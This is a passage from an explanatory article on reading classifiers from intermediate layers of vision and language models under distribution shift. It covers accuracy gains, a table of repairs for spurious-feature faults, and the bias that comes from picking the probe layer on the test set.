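| DINOv2 | 78.0% | 79.3% | 80.4% |
| AIMv2 | 79.4% | 80.1% | 81.2% |
| DINOv3 | 79.8% | 80.2% | 81.5% |

The gains were smaller for models with more pretraining. Across all sizes, the best location removed 15.7% of the errors for ViT and 7.6% for DINOv3. A model that has processed more images is more likely to have processed some that resemble the new data. But the model families also differ in training methods and data quality, and the researchers don't claim that the scale of pretraining is the cause. The number of weights made no significant difference.

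#### Do harder datasets gain more?

In the November study, the rank correlation between a dataset's difficulty and the gain from the best location is 0.87. Difficulty means the average error of probes on the final block's output. Part of the correlation follows from this definition, because a dataset with a 1% error can't gain more than one percentage point.

For the ViT, the pattern reverses if gains are measured as a share of the errors. On flowers, one of the easy datasets, the best location cut the error from 10.1% to 4.7%, or by more than half. On Quickdraw, a set of quick sketches, it cut the error from 56.5% to 52.4%, or by 7%. For DINOv3, the best location didn't reduce the 5.2% error on pet photographs, but it removed 18% of the errors on Quickdraw. So the correlation isn't only due to easy datasets leaving less room for improvement, at least for DINOv3.

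Results were more consistent across language models. In nine models with 1 to 12 billion weights, the best probes read locations about 50% to 70% of the way up. Probing at a fixed location at 60% depth, just before the second half of the block, raised average text classification accuracy by 2.4 points. This fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that a language model's later layers mostly refine its prediction of the next word, which text classification does not require.

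### Choosing a repair

| Fault | Repair | Labelled data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Train the lower layers again, or start from a better pretrained model | Enough examples that break the spurious pattern to learn the feature from |
| Compressed away | Put a classifier on an earlier layer | A validation set from the new data to choose the layer, and ideally more to train the classifier |
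| Weighted wrongly | Retrain the last layer | A small set with labels for both the class and the spurious cue, to balance the groups |

Labels for the spurious cue can be hard to get, because someone has to know what the cue is. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a follow-up method that avoids balancing the groups. It holds back some training examples and gives more weight to those the network gets wrong. This kind of approach is risky when labels are noisy, since some of those examples count as errors only because they are mislabeled. In the Waterbirds tests by Ye and colleagues, two training methods that concentrate on errors did much worse than ordinary training once 10% of the labels were wrong.

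The amount of data can matter more than the fault when choosing which layer to use. When Uselis and Oh trained on 3% or less of the shifted data, an earlier layer scored 5.7 points higher on Waterbirds than the top layer, though the two scored the same with all the data. Someone with few labelled examples may therefore do better with an earlier layer, even when the fault is in the weights.

Uselis and Oh call their strictest setting "zero-shot" because the classifiers are not trained on shifted data. But they used labelled shifted examples to choose the layer, so the method still needs some. They did report results on a separate set from the one they used to choose the layer, which the November study did not do for its best-location figures.

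Choosing the probe location on the test set overstates the gain in accuracy. Suppose a 12-block transformer has 96 possible locations, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and the test set has 1,000 images. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If these errors were independent, the best of the 96 would typically score about 83%, an apparent gain of three points even though no location is better than the others. The real overstatement is smaller because the probes are tested on the same images and make many of the same mistakes.

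Odonnat and colleagues therefore treat the best location as an upper bound. Always using the hidden activations of the final block, which requires no search, gave 42% of the best location's gain on average and beat the standard choice in 64% of cases. These results are slightly favourable because the researchers chose this location after comparing results on the same datasets. It also helped little with corrupted images. On speckle noise, the ViT gained 0.2 points from this fixed location, compared with 3.5 from the best one.

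For the separate task of detecting unfamiliar inputs, layers can be chosen without any shifted data. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) found that the final layer was usually the best single layer, but that averaging the confidence scores of several layers could do better. Their method tries different combinations of layers on unlabelled familiar images and keeps the one whose scores are most concentrated. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the method reduced the share of unfamiliar images that one version of CLIP wrongly accepted from 46% to 29%. Another version improved on average but got worse on one of the four test sets, and transformers trained on labels hardly benefited.
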